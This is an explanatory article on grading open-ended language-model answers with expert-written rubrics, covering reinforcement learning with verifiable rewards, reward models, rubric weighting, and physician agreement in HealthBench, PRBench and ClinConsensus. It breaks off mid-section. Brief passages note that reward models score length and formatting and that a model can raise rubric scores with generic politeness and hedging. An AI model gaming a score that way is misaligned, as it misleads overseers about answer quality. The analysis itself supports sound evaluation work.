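# Rubric-graded evaluation of open-ended answers in medicine, law and creative writing, and the scarcity of expert labels for training

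## Tasks a program can check and tasks it cannot

Rubric-graded evaluation scores written work against an explicit list of criteria, usually with points attached to each. The method comes from educational measurement, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of its use in AI. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now apply it to answers that no program can simply mark right or wrong, such as medical advice, legal analysis and fiction. Ideally, physicians, lawyers and writers would supply the criteria and the grades, but their time is expensive, so developers often give much of the work to another LLM. The quality and supply of expert judgments therefore limit how well anyone can measure these models, and probably also how far training can improve them.

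Consider four requests that someone might type into a chatbot:

- What is 17 × 24?
- I take warfarin for an irregular heartbeat and my knee is very painful. Can I take ibuprofen?
- Write a memo on whether my client, a software firm, can enforce a two-year non-compete clause against an engineer it laid off.
- Write a story of at most 800 words about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter meant for the previous keeper.

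The product is 408, and a program that compares the chatbot's number with 408 settles the matter at once, whoever runs it.

A physician reading the reply about ibuprofen would look for a warning that the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, and probably for another way to treat the pain. Those criteria are fairly firm, but competent physicians could disagree about whether the reply should ask about stomach ulcers before suggesting anything, or whether half a page of caveats is more useful to a person in pain than three sentences. How the patient fares would settle these questions, but that evidence arrives weeks later or never.

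A court's ruling can't reliably serve as an answer key for the memo, because most memos are never tested in court and even a careful one can predict a ruling wrongly. A supervising lawyer would instead check whether the memo finds the governing law, deals with the awkward fact of the layoff, and states accurately what remains unsettled. A program can count the story's words, but grading the rest depends almost entirely on readers' judgment.

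The multiplication is a verifiable task, meaning that a program can check the answer. The other three are open-ended, meaning that they have many acceptable answers and no complete answer key. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that an acceptable answer may satisfy only some aspects of the request. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of task by subjectivity and gives aesthetics and creativity as examples of the subjective kind. This distinction fits the story better than the patient's question, because a bleeding risk is not subjective, but a program still cannot grade the reply.

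### How a score changes a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. It can then continue almost any text plausibly, but that is not enough to answer questions well. Developers usually train it next on example answers, and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

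Suppose a model writes eight answers to a multiplication problem and gets two right, and each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. GRPO, a common training algorithm, in the form that Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) use in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets a push of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight answers score the same, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A useful score therefore has to separate better answers from worse ones. The score is the algorithm's only information about quality, so training depends heavily on how the answers are scored.

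The reward can come from a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on methods for training open language models, named this arrangement reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), though earlier work had tried it on mathematics. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described RLVR as the major new stage of training in 2025, in a review that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied the method to medicine in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, building a training environment from the formulas and scoring scales that clinicians use. Their software draws random patient values, computes the correct result from the formula, and asks the policy to solve the case. It then compares the policy's final answer with the computed one and returns 1 if they match (within 1% for formula-based tasks) and 0 otherwise. The researchers generated about 10,000 cases this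 way, and no physician has to grade the policy's answers.

To build a reward model, developers first ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, a judgment called a pairwise preference. They then train a second model on a large number of these choices until it gives higher scores to the answers people preferred. This training usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works this way, and it applies to both the ibuprofen question and the lighthouse story. Its weakness is that a preference doesn't include a reason. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that reward models tend to base scores on superficial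 features such as length and formatting, and that they need large volumes of comparisons. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff, in which developers can cover open-ended tasks but lose the reliability of a program's check.

An expert, or a language model standing in for one, writes a rubric of criteria for the prompt before any answer is graded. For a patient in pain who takes warfarin, the criteria might be that the reply warns about bleeding, offers an alternative for the pain, and does not tell the patient to stop taking warfarin. A language model acting as judge then decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. According to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), rubric grading is becoming the default way to train models on open-ended tasks.

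Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as a middle ground between program checks and preferences, and note that RLVR is mathematically a special case in which the rubric has a single criterion, "matches the known answer". This is correct, but it doesn't account for who or what judges the criterion. Comparing a number with 408 involves essentially no error, while deciding whether a reply "conveys the seriousness of the risk" does. Plesner and colleagues write that even a verdict on one criterion is a judgment call that no system makes with perfect fidelity, and they call rubric-graded medical and legal tasks "semi-verifiable".

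Developers can combine all of these when training a single model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction-following, and a reward model trained on pairwise preferences for tasks without a checkable answer. For research reports, an LLM judge applies a rubric and marks each criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The developers then collapsed these verdicts into two because "partially satisfied" often failed to match experts' preferences.

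### Checkable parts of uncheckable answers

Most expert answers, including legal memos, contain some parts that a program can check and some that it cannot, so sorting whole tasks into verifiable and open-ended is a simplification. In 2023 a New York judge penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for submitting a brief with citations that ChatGPT had made up. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) notes that a database lookup catches most errors of this kind. It is harder to catch a citation to a real case that does not support the claim.

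*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) sets out the steps an AI agent should follow to check a citation: find the case, fetch the court's opinion, search it for the quoted words, then read it to see what the court held. Software can do nearly everything before the last step by matching text. Verma gives an example from a real filing that accurately cites a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but quotes a sentence that appears nowhere in the opinion. A text search would catch that error, but it would miss a genuine quotation that the lawyer had stretched to cover a different point. Quotations are easy to stretch in legal argument because it often relies on analogy, and two passages can discuss the same doctrine while supporting different propositions.

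Doctors often adjust a drug dose to kidney function, which they can estimate from age, weight and a blood test with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, and a program can check the arithmetic. But the answer key may be wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) cites a clinician review that recommended removing 10.3% of the test questions in MedCalc-Bench, an earlier set of medical calculations. A right answer may also come from a bad procedure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives the example of medication choices that depend on whether someone first checked kidney function, allergies and other drugs. A program that scores only the final choice gives full marks to a policy that skipped those checks and happened to choose correctly, even though the same policy may choose wrongly for the next patient. No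 formula supplies an answer key for deciding how much bleeding risk is worth accepting for how much relief.

The story prompt also has a part that a program can check. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, call a criterion "mechanical" if a program can check it from the text alone, as with a word limit or a forbidden phrase, and "semantic" if checking it requires reading and judgment. They give their LLM judge a Python interpreter so that it can count words instead of estimating. In their training data, drawn from general chat and instruction-following prompts, the judge ran a program in 58.9% of its gradings, so mixed tasks are not unusual. They also treat how a criterion is checked as separate from how important it is. For example, "The keeper never opens the letter" could be an absolute requirement of the prompt and still need a reader to verify it.

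Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that make a task easier to train on:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict tracks real quality closely.
5. Solutions can be ranked, beyond a bare pass or fail.

Multiplication has all of these properties except the ranking. A physician can rank replies to the ibuprofen question, but slowly and one at a time. An LLM judge with a rubric can grade them faster and at scale. Wei remarks that people can make checking easier by doing work in advance, such as preparing an answer key. A rubric works similarly, since an expert writes it once and the judge can apply it thousands of times. This does not automatically improve agreement or accuracy. If two physicians would have written different rubrics, the judge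 will apply whichever one it gets. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the condition formally, saying that a reward is free of noise from subjective disagreement if there is no such disagreement and an efficient verifier exists.

### Measuring agreement between graders

Where no answer key exists, the usual substitute is to have several people grade the same answers independently and see how often they concur. This is inter-rater agreement. The raw percentage misleads, because graders who hand out mostly the same verdict will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Suppose physicians A and B each mark ten answers as acceptable or not:

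| | B: acceptable | B: not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **A: acceptable** | 6 | 1 |
| **A: not acceptable** | 1 | 2 |

They agree on eight answers out of ten, or 80%. But each of them accepts seven. Two people accepting 70% of answers at random would both accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so they would agree on 58% without reading a word. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that was possible beyond chance:

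κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. If the physicians instead both accept eight of the ten answers and each rejects one that the other accepts, they still agree on 80%, but chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa drops to −0.11.

This happens with real graders. Verma had three legal analysts label ten citations from briefs as supporting their claims or not. All three agreed on eight, yet kappa, in a version for more than two graders, was −0.07. That value would result if one analyst dissented on each of the other two citations and the other 28 verdicts were all the same. Verma preferred Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when verdicts are lopsided, and it gave 0.85. Neither figure is a mistake, but ten items that nearly all receive the same verdict contain very little information about whether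 the analysts can tell a good citation from a bad one. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the balance of verdicts.

For scores on a scale, researchers more often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the graders. Suppose one editor gives three stories 3, 5 and 8 points and another gives them 5, 7 and 10. The editors rank the stories identically, but the second is always two points more generous. The ICC is 0.76 if it counts this offset as disagreement, and 1 if it ignores constant differences between graders. The appropriate version depends on how the scores will be used. The offset is harmless when the same editor scores every story, but it seriously distorts pooled results when different editors score different stories.

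Graders can agree closely and still be wrong, as when two physicians were trained on the same outdated guideline.

### What training favours

Training improves whatever developers can score easily and reliably, so the gap between checkable and uncheckable work matters. Karpathy, in another passage that Willison quotes, compares training to practice and says a model can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts, and have an automated process reward each one. Wei goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. His main evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and have so far been solved. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because he also says that tests without a quick, agreed check would struggle to become popular. The milder claim, that ease of checking affects what models get good at, follows from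 how the training loop works. If the score for a medical reply covers only the dose and the word limit, training will target those two things, and the model's weighing of risks will improve only by accident.

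## How criteria become a score

Written criteria are an old remedy for disagreement between graders, which researchers measured long before chatbots existed. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton collected grades from 53 readers on 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, and the researchers deliberately let them use their own standards. On a nine-grade scale, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, so one reader's grades typically explained about a tenth of the variation in another's.

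More than half of the variation in grades was random or came from the private preferences of individual readers. Readers otherwise shared a core of agreement about which papers were good, and most of their systematic differences reflected five "schools of thought" about grading. A written list of criteria mainly reduces the differences between these schools, because someone decides in advance how much, for example, originality counts relative to correct grammar. It can also restrain private preferences, but it does little to prevent random errors, such as a tired reader skipping a paragraph. When graders with a shared list agree more closely, they do so partly because whoever wrote the list chose one school over the others.

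### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

A physician could grade the reply to the patient on warfarin with a holistic rubric, giving it one overall mark from 1 to 5, or with an analytic rubric, giving separate marks for accuracy, safety and clarity. She could also go through a list of statements, such as "warns that the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding", and decide whether each is true of the reply. Chen and colleagues call this kind of list atomic because the grader decides only whether something is present, not how much of it there is. Education specialists often reserve "rubric" for a table that describes weak, middling and strong work on each criterion, and would call a set of yes-or-no items a checklist. AI researchers use "rubric" for both, and their yes-or-no items often carry points.

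Rubrics also differ in how many prompts they fit. A generic criterion such as "The reply addresses relevant drug interactions" fits thousands of medical prompts and takes almost no work to reuse, but the grader has to know which interactions are relevant. The criterion about bleeding is instance-specific, meaning it fits this prompt and few others. It includes the pharmacology the grader would otherwise need to know, so a less expert grader or an LLM judge can apply it. However, an expert has to write a new list of criteria for every prompt.

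### Writing the list

Suppose the physician sits down to write an atomic rubric for the ibuprofen question. Her first draft might be:

- The reply is suitably cautious.
- The reply warns about bleeding and suggests another painkiller.
- The reply mentions the interaction between the drugs.

Graders would judge "suitably cautious" by their own standards, so the rubric writer replaces it with something they can find in the text, such as a list of bleeding signs that need urgent care. She splits the second item because it combines two merits, and a grader who sees only one of them could not mark it correctly. She deletes the third because it largely repeats the warning about bleeding. She then adds anything that a good reply must avoid, gives each item points, and passes the list to a colleague.

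*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) turned much the same habits into rules. The benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, contains 1,100 tasks in finance and law with 19,356 criteria. The 182 professionals who wrote them needed a law degree for the legal tasks, and a master's degree, a CFA qualification or at least six years' experience for the financial ones. Each expert wrote a question from professional life, in about 30% of cases after a conversation with a chatbot, and then wrote 10 to 30 criteria for the final answer. Each criterion had to be correct, cover exactly one thing, repeat nothing else on the list, be objective enough that most readers would reach the same verdict, and contain all the information needed to grade it. "Cites the leading case in the First Circuit" would fail this last test because the grader would have to know the case. One of the legal criteria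 instead gives the case's name, *Glik v. Cunniffe*, and its citation. Together, the criteria were supposed to cover everything in a perfect answer.

The expert set the points for each criterion by choosing one of six labels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole number within that label's range. Critical merits earned 8 to 10 points, important ones 4 to 7 and slight ones 1 to 3, while faults had the same ranges in negative points. A negative criterion describes something a good answer avoids, such as discussing an irrelevant tax provision. Choosing the label first was meant to reduce noise in the weights, though an expert still has to decide whether an omission is critical or important. Weights at the two extremes were more common in law than in finance, which could reflect the subject or professional habit.

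A second expert then reviewed and edited each list, and an automated check looked for violations of the rules. Finally, independent experts reviewed each criterion individually and accepted 93.9% of them as well constructed, accurate and relevant. This is good evidence that the lists contain few bad items, but much weaker evidence that they omit nothing important or that their weights are right. Two experts may also apply an accepted criterion differently. When pairs of experts graded models' answers to 101 of the tasks, their average kappa was 0.589, well above chance but far from perfect, even though experts had written the criteria to be objective.

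### From verdicts to a number

Once a grader has marked each criterion as met or not, Akyürek and colleagues add up the points for the criteria that the answer meets, negative ones included, and divide by the sum of the positive weights:

s = Σ wᵢIᵢ / Σ wᵢ⁺

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and Iᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. In the denominator, wᵢ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight therefore scores 1. The formula comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

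Here is an invented rubric for the ibuprofen question, with verdicts on two replies:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | +10 | met | met |
| Suggests a safer painkiller, such as paracetamol | +6 | met | met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 | not met | met |
| Asks about past stomach ulcers | +3 | not met | met |
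| Tells the patient to stop taking warfarin | −6 | not met | met |

The positive weights add up to 24. Reply A scores 16/24, or 0.67, and Reply B scores (24 − 6)/24, or 0.75. Reply B scores higher, even though a patient with an irregular heartbeat who stops warfarin without supervision may have a stroke.

Now suppose the reviewing physician considers this advice "critically detrimental" and changes its weight from −6 to −10. Reply B drops to 14/24, or 0.58, and Reply A wins. The two physicians agree on every verdict in the table and differ only on how bad one mistake is, but the ranking flips when the penalty exceeds 8 points. Even at −10, the heaviest penalty on the PRBench scale, Reply B keeps more than half of the available points. It would take a penalty of 24 to bring its score to zero.

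A reply can also score below zero. Reply C, which reads in full "Stop the warfarin and take the ibuprofen", meets only the negative criterion and scores −10/24, or −0.42. Akyürek and colleagues average a model's scores over all prompts, then replace the average with zero if it is negative. A model that wrote Reply A to one patient and Reply C to another, with both graded on the same rubric, would average 0.13. Replacing each negative score with zero before averaging would give the dangerous reply the same score as a blank one and raise the model's average to 0.33.

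They also use a second version of the score, which measures how far an answer stands above the worst possible total. For this rubric the worst total is −10 and the best is 24, so the score is the answer's points plus 10, divided by 34. Reply A gets 0.76, Reply B 0.71 and Reply C 0. Even a blank reply gets 0.29, because it does no harm. This version still works when a group of criteria contains only faults, where the ordinary formula would divide by zero. It also gives the same result whether the rubric's author penalizes a fault or rewards its absence. If the physician replaced the last row with "Does not tell the patient to stop taking warfarin" at +10, Reply A's ordinary score would rise from 0.67 to 0.76 with no change in its medical content, while its adjusted score would stay at 0.76.

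The best of the 20 models that Akyürek and colleagues tested scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law on the ordinary formula. A score of about a half could come from an answer with half the merits and no errors, or from one with nearly all the merits and several serious errors. A lawyer would treat these answers very differently, so the verdicts on individual criteria are worth keeping alongside the total.

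### Counting without weights

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids arguments about weights by counting every criterion equally. The benchmark contains 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with exactly 30 yes-or-no criteria. The researchers chose 30 after a pilot in which most cases needed between 28 and 32. Shorter lists missed core content, and longer ones spread the grading over minor details.

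The cases came from 141 physicians, and each took 8 to 16 hours to write, depending on its difficulty. Another physician reviewed each case, though the depth of review varied. One team closely checked a sample of 10–30% of each author's work, while another reviewed the content of about 80% of its cases. The researchers also removed cases on which test answers from existing models scored above 50%, and senior clinicians then audited about a fifth of the rest. Removing the easier cases made the benchmark harder than the original pool, so a low score doesn't mean that a model fails most ordinary patients.

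The lists mix criteria specific to one case with criteria that recur across many cases, such as clear communication and suitable disclaimers. About 42% of the 75,000 criteria appear in only one case. The 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested met 60.2% of a small set of recurring criteria but only 38.8% of the case-specific ones. A model can therefore raise its average score by being polite and well hedged in every reply, even if its answers about the patient's disease are no better.

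To limit the credit for answers that meet only scattered criteria, Zheng and colleagues set a threshold. An answer that meets nine criteria or fewer scores 0, one that meets ten scores 1/21, and each further criterion adds another 1/21, up to 1 for all thirty. They chose ten after hospital physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases and a separate group of physicians graded them. These answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria on average, but the median was 9, so at least half of them would have scored zero. This may be because physicians leave out a lot that they should write down, or because the list covers far more than a good answer needs, and the grades alone can't show which.

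GPT-5.2, the best of the models, met 52.1% of the criteria but scored only 32.9% with the threshold. The formula alone produces a gap of this size. An answer that met 15.63 of the 30 criteria, GPT-5.2's average, would be well past the threshold and still score only (15.63 − 9)/21, or 31.6%. Zheng and colleagues treat such gaps as their central finding and take them to show that many answers earn isolated points without adequate coverage. The number of near misses is better evidence for that claim. In 2,608 of the 27,500 pairings of a model with a case, about one in ten, the answer met eight or nine criteria and so scored zero.

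Any ten items also meet the threshold, so an answer could pass while omitting the step the patient most needed. Where it was possible to pass on generic criteria alone, only about 1% of the passing answers did so. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights ignore how severe an error is, and they leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

### What the design choices cost

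Yes-or-no items are popular because graders tend to agree more when they have fewer options. According to Brown University's *Why Use Rubrics?*, research on grading has found that consistency falls as the number of quality levels rises. But some of this gain in agreement is only arithmetic. Suppose two physicians rate the clarity of a warning at 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. If they switch to pass or fail and both put the pass mark at 3, they now agree, although neither has changed her mind. The new format discards the difference between a 3 and a 4, which may have been real information about the warning. If they both put the pass mark at 4 instead, one passes the warning and the other fails it, although their original ratings were only a point apart.

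Graders therefore tend to disagree most about answers on the boundary between "met" and "not met". The physicians who graded answers for Zheng and colleagues often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as the point at which a symptom becomes an emergency. A "partly met" verdict would describe these answers better, but graders would then have to agree on what counts as partly met.

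An author can recover some of the lost detail by splitting a criterion into smaller ones. A PRBench finance rubric on keeping enough liquid assets through a market shock has a 10-point criterion that requires all four listed steps. An answer with three of the steps earns no points on that criterion, the same as an answer with none. Four separate items would distinguish the two answers, but they would also give the grader more work and award points for parts of a plan that may only work as a whole. Finer criteria also make it easier for trivial items to outnumber important ones, as happened with the longer lists in the ClinConsensus pilot.

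The trouble with Reply B comes from adding points, because enough small merits can always outweigh a fixed penalty. The physician could instead use a gate, a rule that sets the whole score to zero if the reply tells the patient to stop warfarin. This matches how most people think about dangerous advice, but it makes the score very sensitive to a single verdict. If the grader wrongly sees that advice in one out of twenty good replies, that reply gets zero. A gate therefore makes most sense for faults that are both grave and easy to recognise. It makes less sense for a fault like "gives misleading reassurance", because competent graders and LLM judges will often disagree about it.

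Double counting is harder to notice because each criterion looks reasonable on its own. In one PRBench legal task, a client in New Hampshire faces a felony wiretapping charge for filming a police officer with the sound on. One criterion gives 8 points for arguing that the officer could not expect his words on the driveway to go unrecorded. Another gives 8 for the same argument about the inside of the house, and a third gives 8 for saying that the officer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in either place. A lawyer could defend having three criteria, since they serve different steps of the legal argument. But an answer that makes the point once, for both places, will probably earn most or all of the 24 points, while asking for dismissal on First Amendment grounds earns 10. The rubric's author probably did not mean the privacy argument to matter more than twice as much. The benchmark's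 rules forbid repetition, so both the second expert and the automated check must have missed this overlap.

Finally, an answer earns no points for a merit the rubric doesn't list. Severe knee pain in someone who takes warfarin can be a sign of bleeding into the joint. None of the five criteria in the invented rubric mentions this, so a reply that noticed it and sent the patient to be examined would gain no points for what may be its most valuable sentence. The same can happen to a legal memo that reaches a sound result through reasoning its rubric doesn't include. The problem is probably worse for fiction, because readers often value a story for something they could not have specified beforehand. Reviewing the criteria one by one will not reveal such gaps. Experts can find some of them by reading good answers that scored badly and then add the missing criteria, but only after someone has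 written such an answer. A holistic grader could reward the remark about the joint immediately, though another might overlook it or prefer the reply with the longer list of warnings.

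## Medicine: what physicians' criteria capture and how often physicians disagree

Much of the published evidence on how physicians write and apply rubrics comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 and whose scoring formula PRBench borrowed. In each of its 5,000 conversations about health, a model writes the next reply and a grader checks it against the physicians' criteria. Zheng and colleagues, who compare their own benchmark with HealthBench, count 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the rubrics to the AI summaries in Google's search results, and about 30% of the criteria it used described content to avoid.

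The criteria include factual accuracy, sending patients to urgent care when they need it, and following instructions, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). That paper calls the conversations real-world, but *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark built from actual online consultations, classes them as synthetic.

Thousands of the criteria each apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many. One of them is that the answer contains no factual errors. After physicians agreed that a consensus criterion was relevant to a conversation, other physicians, usually two, independently decided whether a model's reply met it. OpenAI published these verdicts, so outsiders can measure how often the physicians disagreed, at least on the consensus criteria.

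### How often physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each combining one conversation, one reply and one criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The rate was lowest for criteria about expressing uncertainty (19.2%) and highest for criteria about asking the patient for more information (30.0%).

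Agreement in more than three quarters of cases sounds high, but physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, which puts agreement by chance alone at 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646. A randomly chosen pair of physicians on the same case disagreed about 22% of the time, so they agreed on 78%:

κ = (0.78 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.38

This kappa was calculated from the published totals; Borgohain and Mariathas do not report it. For comparison, they cite field trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which the kappa for major depression was 0.28, while the most reliable diagnoses reached 0.60 to 0.79. Physicians therefore seem to disagree about as much when grading chatbots as they do in some of the harder parts of their ordinary work.

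Even 0.38 somewhat overstates how well physicians agree on the quality of replies, because it includes agreement that arises only because some criteria are easier to meet than others. If almost every reply meets one criterion and few meet another, graders will agree often without distinguishing good replies from bad ones on either. Removing the differences between criteria lowers kappa to about 0.27, again by rough arithmetic.

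The criterion on factual errors gives a similar result. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), which argues that medical AI neglects what happens to patients after treatment, tabulates 5,105 cases in which two clinicians judged whether an answer was factually accurate. Both judged it accurate in 3,396 cases and inaccurate in 451, and they disagreed in 1,258. Kappa works out at about 0.26. At least one clinician found an error in 1,709 cases, but both did in only about a quarter of those. Where they disagreed, some clinicians may have missed a real error, and others may have marked acceptable medicine as an error because they disliked it.

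Kaul and Khurshid use the same table to show that agreement between graders does not establish their accuracy. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 also graded these answers, and agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. These verdicts are equally consistent with GPT-4.1 always being right and clinicians being right 78.5% of the time, or with GPT-4.1 being right 66.2% of the time and clinicians about 88%. The data cannot show which is closer to the truth, because the only evidence about each answer is the graders' judgment of it.

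### Where the variation comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas also fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in verdicts into three parts. Consistent differences in leniency between physicians account for 2.4%, differences between criteria account for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% is residual. The small share for physicians means that a few harsh graders aren't distorting the benchmark's results. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

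The residual is harder to interpret because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case. They equate the residual with noise in judgment, both a physician's particular reaction to a particular case and inconsistency from one day to the next, but it also includes variation caused by real differences between replies. Suppose one reply to the patient on warfarin warns clearly about bleeding and another never mentions it, and two physicians both mark the first "met" and the second "not met". The physicians agree perfectly, but the verdicts differ between the replies. Neither the physicians' leniency nor the difficulty of the criterion explains that variation, so the model assigns it to the residual.

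The disagreement rate allows a rough correction to the 81.8% residual. If two verdicts on the same case differ 22% of the time, the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement between physicians over the same case therefore accounts for about 61% of the variation, including 2.4 points from differences in leniency. The residual then splits into roughly 59 points of disagreement or inconsistency and 23 points of real differences between cases. The main conclusion holds, because disagreement over particular cases is still the largest component, but that component is considerably smaller than 81.8%.

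The data also don't show how much of the 59 points comes from individual physicians being inconsistent, because no physician graded the same case twice. It could be a lot. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians grading chatbots are similarly inconsistent, averaging over more graders would help. If they instead hold stable but different views of what a patient needs, more graders would only measure the disagreement more precisely. A majority vote usually can't settle a disagreement, because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders.

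### Missing information and medical uncertainty

It would be natural to expect physicians to disagree most where medicine itself is unsettled. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians working separately from the graders had sorted the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared the groups:

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
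|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference from the first group. Missing information more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine uncertainty had no detectable effect.

One plausible explanation is that physicians share an understanding of where medical knowledge is uncertain. If the evidence on a treatment is weak, both graders know it and look for a reply that says so. But when a patient leaves out information, each grader has to guess it. The patient who asks about ibuprofen and warfarin doesn't give her age or mention her kidneys. A physician who imagines a frail woman of 85 will want the reply to ask about these before suggesting anything, while one who imagines a fit 50-year-old may find general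 advice sufficient, so they may grade the same reply differently. This explanation also fits the high disagreement on criteria about asking for more information, but it is a conjecture because the comparison doesn't include what the graders assumed. The groups also contain different questions and may have relied on different criteria.

Borgohain and Mariathas understate the effect when they call it modest on the grounds that the kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Whether two people disagree on a yes-or-no question is largely a matter of chance in any single case, so even a feature that doubles the rate of disagreement explains little of the variation. If better-specified conversations brought the 28.0% down to 13.2%, disagreement across all these cases would fall from 19% to about 13%, or by nearly a third.

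It is less clear whether benchmark developers should do this. Real patients leave things out, and noticing what is missing is part of a physician's job. In the real consultations that Zhou and colleagues collected, physicians were furthest ahead of the models in taking the patient's history, where they scored roughly 70 and every model scored below 50. A benchmark that supplied all the missing facts would have more consistent grades but would no longer test this skill. A rubric could instead name the facts that a reply must ask about, so that graders don't each have to decide.

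### From 34 shared criteria to thousands of specific ones

The 34 consensus criteria are generic and leave more to the grader's judgment, so agreement may be higher than 0.38 on the criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

In the closest test, by Zheng and colleagues, two groups of Chinese physicians independently made 82,500 verdicts on lists that mix case-specific and recurring criteria. Their agreement, measured as macro-F1, averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model that wrote the answers. Macro-F1 measures how well two sets of verdicts match on "met" and on "not met" separately, then averages the results. If both groups say "met" equally often, it equals (1 + κ)/2, so the mean corresponds to a κ of about 0.54. In a sample of 3,000 HealthBench verdicts, *Does the Citation Matter?* puts the physicians' macro-F1 at 0.681, which converts to a κ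 of about 0.36.

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) describes a similar difference between case-specific items and broad ratings in simulated consultations with actors as patients. The researchers ran ten scenarios twice with different actors and checked whether the scores ranked physicians and AI systems in the same order both times. On a scale where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relation, agreement was between 0.545 and 0.915 for items written for the specific case. Broad ratings were more variable, and some, such as how clearly the doctor explained things, had poor reliability.

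The two studies agree on the direction of the advantage, but its size is uncertain because neither compares broad and specific criteria using the same physicians and the same answers. Both also test only whether physicians apply a given list of criteria the same way, not whether they would have written the same list.

### Errors that the criteria miss

A specific criterion can be reliable because it directs the grader to one sentence, but the grader may then overlook a dangerous sentence elsewhere. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on answers that OpenAI's model o3 gave to HealthBench questions. Another model, which didn't see the rubric, inserted a single medical error into each answer, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or a false reassurance. A grader then scored the original and altered answers separately on the same criteria.

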